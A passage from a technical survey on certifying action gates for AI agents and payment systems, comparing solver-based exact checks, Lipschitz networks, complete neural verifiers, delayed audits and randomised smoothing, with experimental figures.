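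A mixed-integer solver is another option. It optimises linear expressions in which some variables must be whole numbers, and variables restricted to 0 or 1 can represent an "or". Its constraints must be linear, so it cannot represent a ball directly. Delattre and colleagues enclosed the ball in a flat-sided shape, which keeps the proof sound but may cause some unnecessary refusals. They used this solver to check learned gates, which took about 1.7 seconds per record.

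CAGE-Exact can also report that it does not support the rule. It examines the rule's syntax tree, the structured form a compiler makes from source code, and rejects anything beyond affine comparisons and choices between categories. For rejected rules, Delattre and colleagues use a gate learned from examples. The certificate then applies only to the learned gate, so an SMT solver would be better where it can handle the written rule.

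### Solvers in access control, medicine and law

Researchers already use solvers to check written rules, usually to find out whether a rule has some property for every possible input before it goes into use. A certifying gate takes the rule as given and checks only the neighbourhood of one record while the system is running. Both checks can use the same query with different limits on the inputs.

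This kind of testing has been used longest in access control. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) translated access policies into solver formulas, and *Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (2023) did the same for a Linux security system. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) uses a solver to compare two versions of a cloud policy by searching for a request that one version allows and the other does not.

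The closest parallel to CAGE-Exact's restriction on rules is *Cedar* (2024), which presents an authorisation language deliberately limited so that solver checks stay decidable. Because groups can contain other groups, the solver could return false alarms in which two teams each belonged to the other, unless a condition ruled out circular membership. Stating that condition for all possible teams caused timeouts and "unknown" results, so Cedar's compiler states it only for the teams and users that a rule refers to. A proof on paper shows that this is enough. The compiler also represents whole numbers as 64-bit values, so its checks apply to machine arithmetic rather than idealised integers. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this compiler to check policies written by a language model against a target fixed in advance.

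*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) points out that such tools usually assume implicitly that the policy is complete. The payment gate needs the same assumption. If the rule has no limit for one of the listed sources, the program cannot test that branch and has to refuse.

The most detailed independent test comes from medicine. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) is a preprint by employees of Waymark, which provides care to patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They wrote 832 sets of clinical rules, 612 of which violated a stated safety property, and determined the right answers by trying every input or exploring every reachable state. The solver Z3 found all 612 violations with no false alarms, taking about 3 milliseconds per set. The rules were synthetic and used only yes-or-no values,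 categories and bounded whole numbers, so these times may not carry over to larger rules with continuous measurements.

The same team also encoded three published medical guidelines. One calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy when systolic blood pressure is at least 160 or diastolic pressure is at least 110. In a version that wrongly used "and" instead of "or", the solver found a case where a patient with one dangerous reading would have gone untreated. For a time, the team's own checking program also wrongly reported a solver timeout as proof that the rule was safe. They found the error by comparing the program's results with the known answers. In a payment gate, the same fault would approve a payment when the solver timed out.

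Real legislation can be much larger. *CUTECat* (2024) ran a solver-based test generator on 19,655 lines of code and specification for French housing benefits, and produced 186,390 tests in less than seven hours of processor time. Legal code of this kind has no loops or recursion, which makes it easier to analyse. The result shows that solvers can handle real legal code, but the tool looks for crashes and for missing or conflicting provisions, so it does not certify individual decisions.

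*Soteria* (2026) checks a language-model agent's whole plan before the agent runs it. It proves, for example, that the conditions for cancelling a reservation will hold whenever the plan reaches the cancellation step. The proof relies on guarantees about each tool's output, whereas CAGE-Exact waits for the output and allows for errors in it.

### Testing the program itself

To test whether the program matches the formula, Delattre and colleagues compared CAGE-Exact with Open Policy Agent, the independent policy engine from their other experiments. They generated 200 rules with two to six branches, up to twelve constraints and up to eight numbers, and tested each on 1,000 records. The policy engine evaluated each rule at the worst points, and its verdicts matched those of CAGE-Exact in all 200,000 comparisons. CAGE-Exact also refused all 20 rules it was not designed to support.

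The worst points came from the formula εw/‖w‖, not from the policy engine, so the comparison mainly tests whether both programs read and evaluate the rules in the same way. The proof justifies the formula, and the researchers also looked for counterexamples by sampling points from the ball and, for rules with one or two numbers, checking dense grids.

The 200,000 comparisons are also not independent, because they involve only 200 rules. If each rule counts as one trial and none failed, up to 1.5 per cent of rules from the same generator could still be faulty, at 95 per cent confidence. For the unsupported rules, with 20 successes out of 20, the failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

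Cedar's developers have run similar tests on a larger scale. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), they compare the working program with a formally verified model every day. They test each target for six hours, generating millions of inputs for most targets. These and related tests uncovered 21 bugs, including one from an outside package for reading internet addresses and another from two ways of measuring text length. The tests missed an error that could make the program run forever, because the inputs that triggered it were extremely rare. They also missed faults in handling malformed rules, because the generator produced only well-formed ones.

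A proof about the program can cover inputs that tests miss. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proves that its enforcement function accepts a request exactly when the written policy does, for all policies and requests in its language. Delattre and colleagues prove the worst-point formula correct, but they only test the code that reads and applies a rule.

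## Certifying a learned gate when no written rule exists

A payment company may have no written rule for fraud, only past transactions that its staff have marked as fraudulent or legitimate. It can train a neural network on these examples and use it as the gate. For each record and proposed action, the network computes a score h(s, x, a). A positive score means "safe", and a score of zero or less means "unsafe".

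The program still lists the branches, but the branch test has to prove that h stays positive for every number within ε of the observed one. This proves less than the exact test of a written rule. It shows that the network gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, but that answer may be wrong. Whether it is correct depends on the network's *fidelity*, which is how closely it agrees with the safety rule it approximates.

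### The Lipschitz test

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its value changes by at most L per unit of change in its input. For the gate, this means that in every branch s′

|h(s′, x′, a) − h(s′, x, a)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

Delattre and colleagues use this property in a version of their method called CAGE-Lip, which works as follows:

1. Compute the score of the observed numbers in every branch.
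2. Find the lowest of these scores.
3. Allow the action only if the lowest score is above Lε.

This works because every record (s′, x′) in the neighbourhood has a label s′ on the list, so h(s′, x, a) > Lε. Its numbers x′ differ from the observed numbers x by at most ε, so replacing x with x′ lowers the score by at most Lε. Therefore h(s′, x′, a) ≥ h(s′, x, a) − Lε > 0.

The proof never compares scores from different branches, so the score may jump when the label changes. L only has to limit how much the score changes with the numeric inputs.

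Suppose a network has learned the payment rule perfectly, and its score is the distance to the limit, q(s) − x. Then L = 1, and with ε = 0.10 every branch needs a score above 0.10. For the observed risk score of 0.46, the network gives 0.14 in the credit check branch and 0.06 in the sanctions screen branch. Because 0.06 is below 0.10, the gate refuses, as the exact test does.

### Building a network with a known constant

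A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. If each layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, the whole network stretches it by at most the product of those factors. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its factor is the largest amount by which W can scale a vector's length. The linear layers are separated by non-linear steps, usually the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which never increases a distance.

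A small network, adapted from an example by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025), in *MIBP-Cert*, shows the calculation:

h(x₁, x₂) = 1 + max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches distances by a factor of √2. The ReLUs don't increase distances, and the final subtraction can stretch them by another factor of √2. The network therefore has Lipschitz constant √2 · √2 = 2.

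Ordinary training often produces a large product, which makes the test useless. Designers therefore usually give every layer a factor of 1. One way is to use *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain such layers:

- **Penalty.** The training program penalises matrices that are far from orthogonal. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the constant may be slightly above 1.
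- **Construction.** The program trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the layer's matrix from it, for example as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ.
- **Restricted steps.** The program starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only in ways that keep them orthogonal.

Delattre and colleagues built their gate with *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library of such layers. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports much larger networks of this type, image classifiers with a billion parameters. But Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, which language models rely on, have no finite Lipschitz constant. The test therefore does not apply directly to an ordinary language model.

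Even with a known constant, the gate will refuse almost everything if the scores are tiny, so training must also push the scores of safe examples above Lε. One suitable method adds a penalty of max(0, Lε − h) for each safe example and the reverse for each unsafe one.

### What an overestimate of L costs

Multiplying the layers' factors can overestimate L. Suppose one layer leaves x₁ unchanged and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. Each layer has a factor of 1, so their product is 1. But together they halve both numbers, so the true L is 0.5.

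The test remains sound if L is too large, but it demands an extra margin. Let K be the true constant and m the distance from the observed numbers to the nearest unsafe point in any branch. If the network gives no unsafe point a positive score, its lowest branch score can be at most Km. The test requires that score to exceed Lε, so it can pass only if

Km > Lε, or m > (L/K)ε.

With K = 0.5 and L = 1, the distance must exceed 2ε.

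In the payment example, suppose the network outputs half the distance to the limit. At an observed risk score of 0.40, the stricter limit is 0.12 away, so the payment is safe for ε = 0.10. The network outputs 0.06. With the true constant, L = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 and the payment passes. With L = 1, the threshold is 0.10 and the gate refuses the payment. At that setting, the gate allows only risk scores below 0.32, while the exact test allows them up to 0.42.

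The network's score can also fall short of Km, because it may not rise at its steepest rate all the way from the boundary. Delattre and colleagues write this shortfall as δ = m − h/K, where h is the lowest branch score, and the full condition becomes m > (L/K)ε + δ. In their tests, a bound on the local slope was about 0.98, compared with a certified constant of 1. Overestimating L therefore had almost no effect, and the shortfall caused most of the needless refusals. If δ is negative, the network has overestimated the distance to danger, and the gate can give a false allow.

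They reduced the shortfall by multiplying the numerical inputs by a constant factor, so that the network could distinguish small differences, and raising L by the same factor. On server readings, a factor of 4 let the gate allow every provably safe decision. But on one finance rule, factors of 4 or more led to false allows when two or more labels could be wrong. The designer must therefore choose the factor on one set of records and test it on another.

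### Finding the lowest score exactly

The Lipschitz test may refuse a case even when the score stays positive throughout the neighbourhood. Given enough time, a complete verifier can settle these cases by determining whether the score reaches zero anywhere in the neighbourhood.

One method uses the mixed-integer solvers described in the previous section. A ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a variable t that can only be 0 or 1 can represent the choice. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the solver replaces y = max(0, z) with four linear constraints:

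y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

Setting t = 1 forces y = z, and t = 0 forces y = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so the solver can find the lowest score exactly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of t values, so the search can take a very long time.

*Bound propagation* is faster. It carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. If x₁ and x₂ are each between 0 and 2 in the small network above, the first ReLU returns between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so the score is at least 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. This bound is below the true minimum, because no input makes the first ReLU return 0 while the second returns 2.

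Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs. They can replace the second ReLU with a straight line that is never below it, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This raises the bound on the score to 0, which still does not prove the score is positive.

*Branch and bound* then splits the problem by the settings of the ReLUs, not by label. The score is 1 + 2x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂, and 1 + x₁ + x₂ if x₁ < x₂. Both are at least 1, so the proof succeeds after a single split.

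| Method | Lower bound on the score | Proves that it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranges | −1 | no |
| Linear bounds | 0 | no |
| Lipschitz test | 0.17 | yes |
| Linear bounds with one split | 1 (exact) | yes |

The Lipschitz figure comes from the centre of the square, where the score is 3. The corners are √2 away, so the score is at least 3 − 2√2. On other networks, the Lipschitz test may do worse than the linear bounds.

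### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered that year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered 13 tools. The 2026 problems involved 553 networks, ranging in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

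α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It runs bound propagation on graphics processors and combines it with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer solver. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Commercial software has also begun to include these methods. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the winning tool from the company's Deep Learning Toolbox, which has supported it since release R2026a. The networks in that example advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. With five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, they are closer in size to a payment gate than a large image classifier is.

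The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable test for a claim that a property holds, so they treat that claim as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For a gate, wrongly claiming that a property holds is the dangerous error, because it allows an unsafe action.

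Some tools in the competition also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A gate that needs a deterministic certificate cannot use these methods.

Rounding can make results unreliable when the score is near zero. In 2026, a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned full points, but the organisers did not count it against tools that claimed the property held. A gate can reduce this problem by requiring the lowest score to exceed zero by a small margin that covers the rounding error.

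### Comparing the tests on the same gates

Delattre and colleagues applied both tests to the same trained gates in three simulated domains, with Open Policy Agent's answers as ground truth. They used a mixed-integer solver as the complete verifier because they could not run α,β-CROWN in their environment.

| Domain | Provably safe decisions allowed: Lipschitz | Provably safe decisions allowed: complete | False allows among allowed decisions: Lipschitz | False allows among allowed decisions: complete |
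|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 32% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Server monitoring | 35% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Security operations | 37% | 100% | 0 | 0.85% |

The Lipschitz test took 7 to 17 milliseconds per record, and the complete verifier about 1.7 seconds. A gate could use the faster test first and call the complete verifier only when that test fails. Delattre and colleagues instead suggest using the complete verifier offline to find out whether needless refusals come from the gate or from the test.

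The 0.85 per cent comes from errors in the network, not in the verifier. The network had learned the rule for security operations imperfectly and gave positive scores to some neighbourhoods that contained unsafe records. The complete verifier correctly certified those scores. The Lipschitz test required a larger score, so it refused the same records and happened to hide the network's errors. Replacing a conservative test with a complete one can therefore increase false allows, even though both prove only true statements about the network.

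In another benchmark, with 800 records per domain, the Lipschitz gate allowed about 65 per cent of provably safe decisions. It gave no false allows, but the sample is small and the true rate could be as high as 2.2 per cent. The network classified only about 91 per cent of the observed records correctly, and a similar network without a certificate had a false-allow rate of 23 per cent. The gate probably did better because many of the network's errors lay close to its boundary, where scores are low and the Lipschitz test refuses.

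### When the certificate is valid and the gate is wrong

Errors with high scores still get through the gate. Of 10,000 real card records, 6,032 were safe as observed but unsafe somewhere in the neighbourhood, which is the set on which Delattre and colleagues tested the language models. Their Lipschitz gate wrongly allowed 1.5 per cent of these, about 90 records.

False allows made up 8.2 per cent of everything the gate allowed. The share was this high because the gate refused most records. If the 90 records were all of its false allows, it allowed only about 1,100 records in total. A gate can therefore let through a small share of the dangerous records while a noticeable part of its approvals are unsafe.

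A harder test used real fraud labels in place of a rule. The network detected fraud poorly. Given one fraudulent and one legitimate transaction, it ranked them correctly about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The Lipschitz gate certified 72 per cent of the legitimate transactions (the two figures match by coincidence). When the researchers altered fraudulent transactions within the budget, the gate allowed 41 per cent of them. A comparable gate that checked only the observed record allowed 47 to 49 per cent, so certification helped little.

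The 41 per cent comes from the network's own errors. When the gate allows an altered transaction, the certificate guarantees that the network's score is positive for every record within the budget, including the original. The network would therefore have given those fraudulent transactions a positive score without any alteration. Brau and colleagues likewise note that if any classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong for nearby inputs.

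Randomised smoothing, which averages the network's answers over noisy copies of the record, let through 4.4 per cent of the fraud but certified only 40 per cent of the legitimate transactions. Its certificate also concerns the learned gate, so the 4.4 per cent is a measurement on this data, not a guarantee about fraud.

Fraud labels also exist only for transactions that took place, so the other records in the neighbourhood have no labels. Two transactions with identical fields may have different labels because only one was made with a stolen card. No gate that uses only those fields can classify both correctly.

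Irrelevant inputs can also reduce fidelity. Delattre and colleagues simulated a rule that depended on five numbers and added others that had no effect. The learned gate agreed with the rule 93 per cent of the time with 20 numbers in total, but only 74 per cent with 100. When they gave the gate only the five relevant numbers, agreement returned to 98 per cent. To use this remedy, the designer must know which inputs matter or find out from the data.

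Errors in the training examples can also produce wrong gates. Lorenz and colleagues apply mixed-integer methods to training itself. For each network parameter, their program computes a range covering the values it could take under any permitted corruption of the data, including wrong categories and labels. If all networks within these ranges classify a test example correctly, no permitted corruption can have changed that result. The method takes a lot of computation because it solves two optimisation problems per parameter at every training step. It also depends on a declared limit to the corruption, much as the gate depends on its budget.

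### Auditing allowed cases

Because a certificate cannot establish fidelity, the operator has to measure it while the gate is in use. The correct decision is often known only later, for example when a customer reports a payment as fraudulent. In a *delayed audit*, the operator records the allowed cases, waits for their outcomes and counts how many should have been refused.

Delattre and colleagues simulated this with the card data. The answers arrived after an hour, a day or a week. A monitor then compared two groups of 500, 2,000 or 5,000 audited cases and raised an alarm if the error rate had risen by more than a threshold of 2 or 5 percentage points. This gave 18 combinations of settings.

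When the researchers introduced a large change in the labels, the monitor detected it in every run in 15 of the 18 settings, with no false alarms. Detection took about as long as the answers took to arrive, and the monitor reduced exposed cases from 6,192 to between 69 and 489. When the researchers made the gate slightly too permissive, the monitor detected the change only with the 2-point threshold, and in just 33 to 67 per cent of runs. That threshold also caused false alarms in about 17 per cent of fault-free runs when the groups were small. Audits can therefore catch a sudden failure fairly reliably, but may miss a small decline for a long time.

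An operator may also want an upper limit on the gate's error rate. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence limit assumes that the operator looks at the data only once. Someone who checks after every audit and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Delattre and colleagues used a limit that remains valid however often the operator looks. It fell to 2.1 per cent after about 500 to 1,000 audits. With a single planned look, 142 audits without an error would have been enough to reach 2.1 per cent.

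The 2.1 per cent figure calls for caution because the same experiment gives a baseline false-allow rate of 28 to 34 per cent. The two figures cannot both describe the same error rate for the same gate, and Delattre and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have divided by a different total for each figure, since only about 3 per cent of the card transactions were fraudulent.

A limit based on all past audits also reacts slowly. In a partly simulated test, the error rate jumped from 2 to 12 per cent, and the limit stopped the gate only after another 9,881 audits, because the earlier good results still counted. Comparing two groups is better suited to sudden changes, so an operator needs both.

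Neither method can detect a gate that has become too strict, because the operator audits only what the gate allowed. To measure needless refusals, someone also has to find out what would have been right in a sample of the refused cases.

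## What enumeration gains over sampling

A gate could test a payment by picking records at random from the neighbourhood, applying the safety rule to each, and allowing the payment if none fails. This requires no list of cases and no proof, and it works even for a learned gate whose code nobody can read. The result is weaker, though, because a sample with no failures only limits how much of the neighbourhood can be unsafe, and that limit may be wrong.

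### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of the neighbourhood is unsafe. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n because ln 20 is close to 3. So 3,000 clean samples show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.1 per cent of the neighbourhood is unsafe. A bound of one in a billion takes about three billion samples. Delattre and colleagues measured 0.08 milliseconds per record for a learned gate without a certificate. At that speed, testing a single payment would take almost three days.

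A gate needs more samples when the unsafe region is smaller. For the payment with an observed score of 0.46, suppose the program picks one of the two labels and a score between 0.36 and 0.56 at random. A tenth of these records are unsafe, so 30 draws will probably find one. If the observed score is 0.4201, the only unsafe records are sanctions screens with scores between 0.52 and 0.5201. These make up one draw in 4,000, so the program needs about 12,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The exact test checks both payments with two comparisons.

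Sampling gets harder as the rule takes in more numbers. Suppose a rule has one affine constraint, and the nearest unsafe point is at 90 per cent of the permitted error ε. With one number, 5 per cent of the range is unsafe, and about 60 random draws give a 95 per cent chance of hitting the unsafe part. With eight numbers, only 0.008 per cent of the ball is unsafe, and the same chance takes about 37,000 draws. The worst-point formula takes one comparison in both cases.

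A small unsafe region can still pose a significant risk, because errors in use may not be random like the samples. A stale cache, for example, may produce the same wrong label and score every time.

### Proving most of the input space and sampling the rest

Sampling is better suited to estimating how often a program fails in ordinary use, where a very rare failure matters little. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines sampling with proofs. Its tool, DiSE, divides the possible inputs into regions along the program's "if" conditions. When a solver proves that the program gives the same result throughout a region, DiSE stops sampling there and instead samples the regions that the solver cannot settle.

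In one example, a safety monitor reads a single number. It always works below 50, but from 50 upwards it may fail under a condition too complicated for the solver. Small numbers are far more common in use, and only 0.57 per cent of inputs reach 50. One solver call therefore proves that the monitor works for the other 99.43 per cent. The tool then draws only from inputs of 50 or more, and each draw is worth about 176 draws from the whole range.

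If the unsettled region holds a share w of all inputs, n clean samples from it limit the overall failure rate to about 3w/n. For a limit of one in a billion, this gives:

| Share of inputs left unproved | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 billion |
| 0.57% (the monitor) | 17 million |
| 0.1% | 3 million |
| 0.0001% | 3,000 |
| one in a billion or less | none |

These numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment. Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 programs from a software verification competition. Plain sampling had the narrowest median margin, at ±0.0005, compared with ±0.0030 for DiSE and ±0.043 for a purely symbolic version. It also beat DiSE on 62 of the programs. But it never gave an exact answer, while DiSE gave one for 59 programs and the symbolic version for 51. The competition supplies no data on how people use these programs, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small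 inputs are more common. They also left out 475 of the original 601 programs, mostly because their tool could not process them or ran out of time.

DiSE has a clearer advantage when the event is rare. In one test, an event affected 0.67 per cent of inputs, and the task was to determine whether its rate was above or below a given threshold. DiSE needed about 520 samples however close the threshold was to the true rate. Plain sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 samples when the two were within 0.05 percentage points of each other. In another test, plain sampling became more efficient than DiSE once the event affected more than about 1 per cent of inputs.

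Similarly, if the solver timed out on one of a payment gate's nine branches, the gate could prove the other eight and sample the ninth, but it would lose its deterministic guarantee. Ray and Thakkar's bound also assumes that the input distribution is known exactly, whereas the budget (d, ε) assigns no probabilities to the branches.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can support a claim about every point in a neighbourhood if the designer first changes the gate. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to the numbers many times and records how many of the noisy copies the gate calls safe. This share, p(x), changes gradually as x moves, even if the original gate's answers jump, because the noisy copies of two nearby points cover mostly the same values. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

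p(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ε/σ) for every x′ within ε of x.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, to find the worst case. Among gates with the same initial share of safe copies, the share falls most when the centre of the noise moves by ε if the gate returns "safe" on one side of a flat boundary and "unsafe" on the other. If x is zσ from the boundary, the share of safe copies is Φ(z). Moving x straight towards the boundary by ε reduces z by ε/σ, which gives the formula.

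Delattre and colleagues use smoothing in CAGE-RS, a version of their method for learned gates that they can run but not inspect:

1. List the branches, as in the other versions.
2. In each branch, run the gate on 2,000 noisy copies of the numbers.
3. From the number of safe answers, compute a lower confidence bound on p.
4. Apply the formula, and allow the action only if the result reaches a pass mark of 0.90 in every branch.

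The program lists all the labels instead of sampling them, so the labels add no sampling error. The certificate covers the smoothed gate, but not how faithfully that gate follows the safety rule.

A pass mark of 0.90 makes the gate stricter than the exact test, even with unlimited samples. For a flat boundary at distance m, the gate allows the action only if m ≥ ε + σΦ⁻¹(0.90). With ε = σ = 0.10, the minimum distance is 0.228, compared with 0.10 for the exact test. A pass mark of 0.50 would remove the difference, but then half the noisy copies could fail at the worst point.

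### Sharing the error allowance

Each confidence bound has some chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one of several is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. Delattre and colleagues therefore set an error allowance of 0.001 per decision and divide it equally among the branches. With nine branches, each gets about 0.00011. If all 2,000 copies in a branch pass, the calculation is:

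- Lower confidence bound: (0.001/9)^(1/2000) ≈ 0.9955.
- Distance from the boundary: Φ⁻¹(0.9955) ≈ 2.61.
- After subtracting ε/σ = 1: Φ(1.61) ≈ 0.946.

This is above the pass mark of 0.90 and leaves room for up to six failed copies in the branch. But with a pass mark of 0.95, the gate would refuse every record, because even a perfect sample gives only 0.946. Delattre and colleagues observed this in experiments with a pass mark of 0.95 and ε = 0.10. Smoothing allowed nothing in any of the three domains, while the Lipschitz test allowed 36 to 51 per cent of provably safe decisions.

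An allowance of 0.001 covers one decision. After 1,000 decisions, the allowances sum to 1, so they no longer limit the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Suppose the operator wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any wrong certificate in a million decisions. Each decision then gets an allowance of 0.00000001, which the nine branches share. A perfect sample now gives a lower confidence bound of 0.9897, which the formula reduces to about 0.906. A single failed copy lowers the result to about 0.897, and the gate refuses.

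The payment shows what this costs. Suppose it has nine admissible labels, the strictest limit is still 0.52, and the gate has learned the rule perfectly. The strictest branch then passes up to these scores:

| Test | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.42 |
| Smoothing, unlimited samples | 0.29 |
| Smoothing, 2,000 samples, allowance of 0.001 per decision | about 0.25 |
| Smoothing, 2,000 samples, 0.01 shared over a million decisions | about 0.18 |

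The last two rows give the score at which the branch passes half the time, since the answer depends on the random noise.

Extra samples can make up for a smaller allowance. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the allowance per branch, so about 4,500 samples would bring the perfect result back from 0.906 to 0.946. But real gates rarely produce perfect samples. Delattre and colleagues measured the share of provably safe finance decisions that each scheme allowed over different numbers of decisions:

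| Scheme | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 0.001 for each decision | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Smoothing, 0.01 shared equally | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Lipschitz test | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

In the other two domains, smoothing fell to zero sooner. Delattre and colleagues also tried making the allowance for decision t proportional to 1/t², which gives early decisions a larger allowance. The gate then allowed 21 per cent at first and almost nothing later because, by the calculation above, with nine branches and 2,000 samples, the allowance becomes so small after about 2,100 decisions that even a perfect sample fails. Varying the number of samples, up to 8,000, raised the share to between 22 and 29 per cent, but took 4 to 16 times as much sampling.

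These results count against smoothing mainly if the operator needs every certificate to be correct. If a certificate is wrong, the true worst-case share is below 0.90, but the action may still be safe. An operator who accepts an average of one wrong certificate per thousand decisions can keep the fixed allowance and the 12 per cent. Part of the remaining gap to the Lipschitz test comes from the small sample. On the trained gates compared in the previous section, smoothing with 10,000 samples per branch allowed 32 to 34 per cent of provably safe decisions, almost as many as the Lipschitz test, but took 61 to 132 milliseconds per record, several times as long.

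Longer lists of branches also hurt smoothing. When the budget rose from one wrong label to two, the list in one setting grew from 8 branches to 24. The share that smoothing allowed fell from 5 per cent to zero, while the Lipschitz test's share fell from 59 to 51 per cent. Delattre and colleagues attribute the collapse to dividing the allowance among more branches, but it more likely happened because the gate was already close to the pass mark and each added branch was another chance to miss it. Dividing the allowance has only a small effect. With 36 branches, a perfect sample of 2,000 still gives 0.941, compared with 0.947 for eight, and the number of failed copies a branch can have falls only from six to five.

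### Counting every outcome instead of sampling

If the noise can take only a limited number of values, the program can try them all and compute p exactly, so it needs no error allowance. Levine and Feizi (2020) did this for image classifiers in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their attacker can place a small square anywhere in the image and change every pixel inside it, as a sticker on a road sign would.

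An earlier defence showed the classifier a few randomly chosen pixels at a time and took a vote over many such choices. On small images of digits it worked best with 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so it had to sample. Levine and Feizi instead show the classifier one vertical strip at a time. A photograph 32 pixels wide has only 32 strips, counting those that wrap around the edge, so the classifier can vote on all of them in 32 runs. The sampled version needs 10,000 to 100,000 runs.

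A square m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s. With m = 5 and s = 4, it touches 8 strips. Each of those strips could switch its vote from the winning class to its closest rival, and each switch reduces the lead by 2. A lead of 17 votes is therefore always enough for a certificate, and 16 is enough if the winner also wins ties.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a sampled version of the strip method certified 50.4 per cent of images. Counting all the strips raised this to 57.4 per cent, and also letting the classifier abstain on unclear strips raised it to 58.1 per cent. On handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 16.3, 22.2 and 53.2 per cent. Counting gained seven points on the photographs and about six on the digits. The large improvement on digits came mostly from abstention, because many strips of a digit image are entirely black and a classifier that can't abstain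 has to guess.

Enumeration removes the sampling error and allows a more lenient condition for certification. The sampled method estimates only the winner's share and assumes that all other votes go to one rival. With 8 of 32 strips exposed, the winner therefore needs more than 75 per cent of the votes. Suppose it has 20 votes and four other classes have 3 each. The winner's share is 62.5 per cent, so the sampled method cannot certify the image, however many samples it takes. Counting every vote gives the winner a lead of 17 over each rival, which is enough. Levine and Feizi report that a later method, PatchGuard, gives a tighter certificate than theirs.

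The same idea works for gates that use tables of categories and numbers. A *decision stump* compares one field with a threshold and awards points according to the result, and a gate can add up points from many stumps. If the noise in each field is independent, a program can compute the exact distribution of the total by adding one field at a time. Suppose a gate returns "safe" when at least two of three fields pass, and each passes with probability 0.99 under noise. After two fields, the chances of two, one and no passes are 0.9801, 0.0198 and 0.0001. After the third, the chance of at least two passes is 0.9997. With ε = σ, the smoothing formula turns this into 0.993, while 2,000 samples that were all safe gave 0.946. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, and their certificates cover categorical and numerical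 fields together.

### When there are too many cases to list

Listing every possibility is impractical when the discrete part is text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), an attacker who adds three tokens to a message can choose from 27 trillion endings. Delattre and colleagues' earlier paper on filters for text and images instead uses *hybrid smoothing*, which replaces some tokens at random, adds normally distributed noise to the image, and estimates one probability from the combined samples.

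The proof is again based on the worst-case classifier, the one whose chance of answering correctly falls most when the input changes. This classifier gives the wrong answer on the noisy outcomes that the change makes more likely, as measured by the ratio of each outcome's probabilities before and after the change. With text alone, these ratios take only a few separate values, so there may be no cut-off that matches the estimated probability exactly. Continuous noise in the image makes the ratios vary continuously, so an exact cut-off exists and the proof needs only one equation with one unknown. If the noise picks replacement tokens evenly from the vocabulary, the result depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and not on which ones, so one calculation covers all 27 trillion endings.

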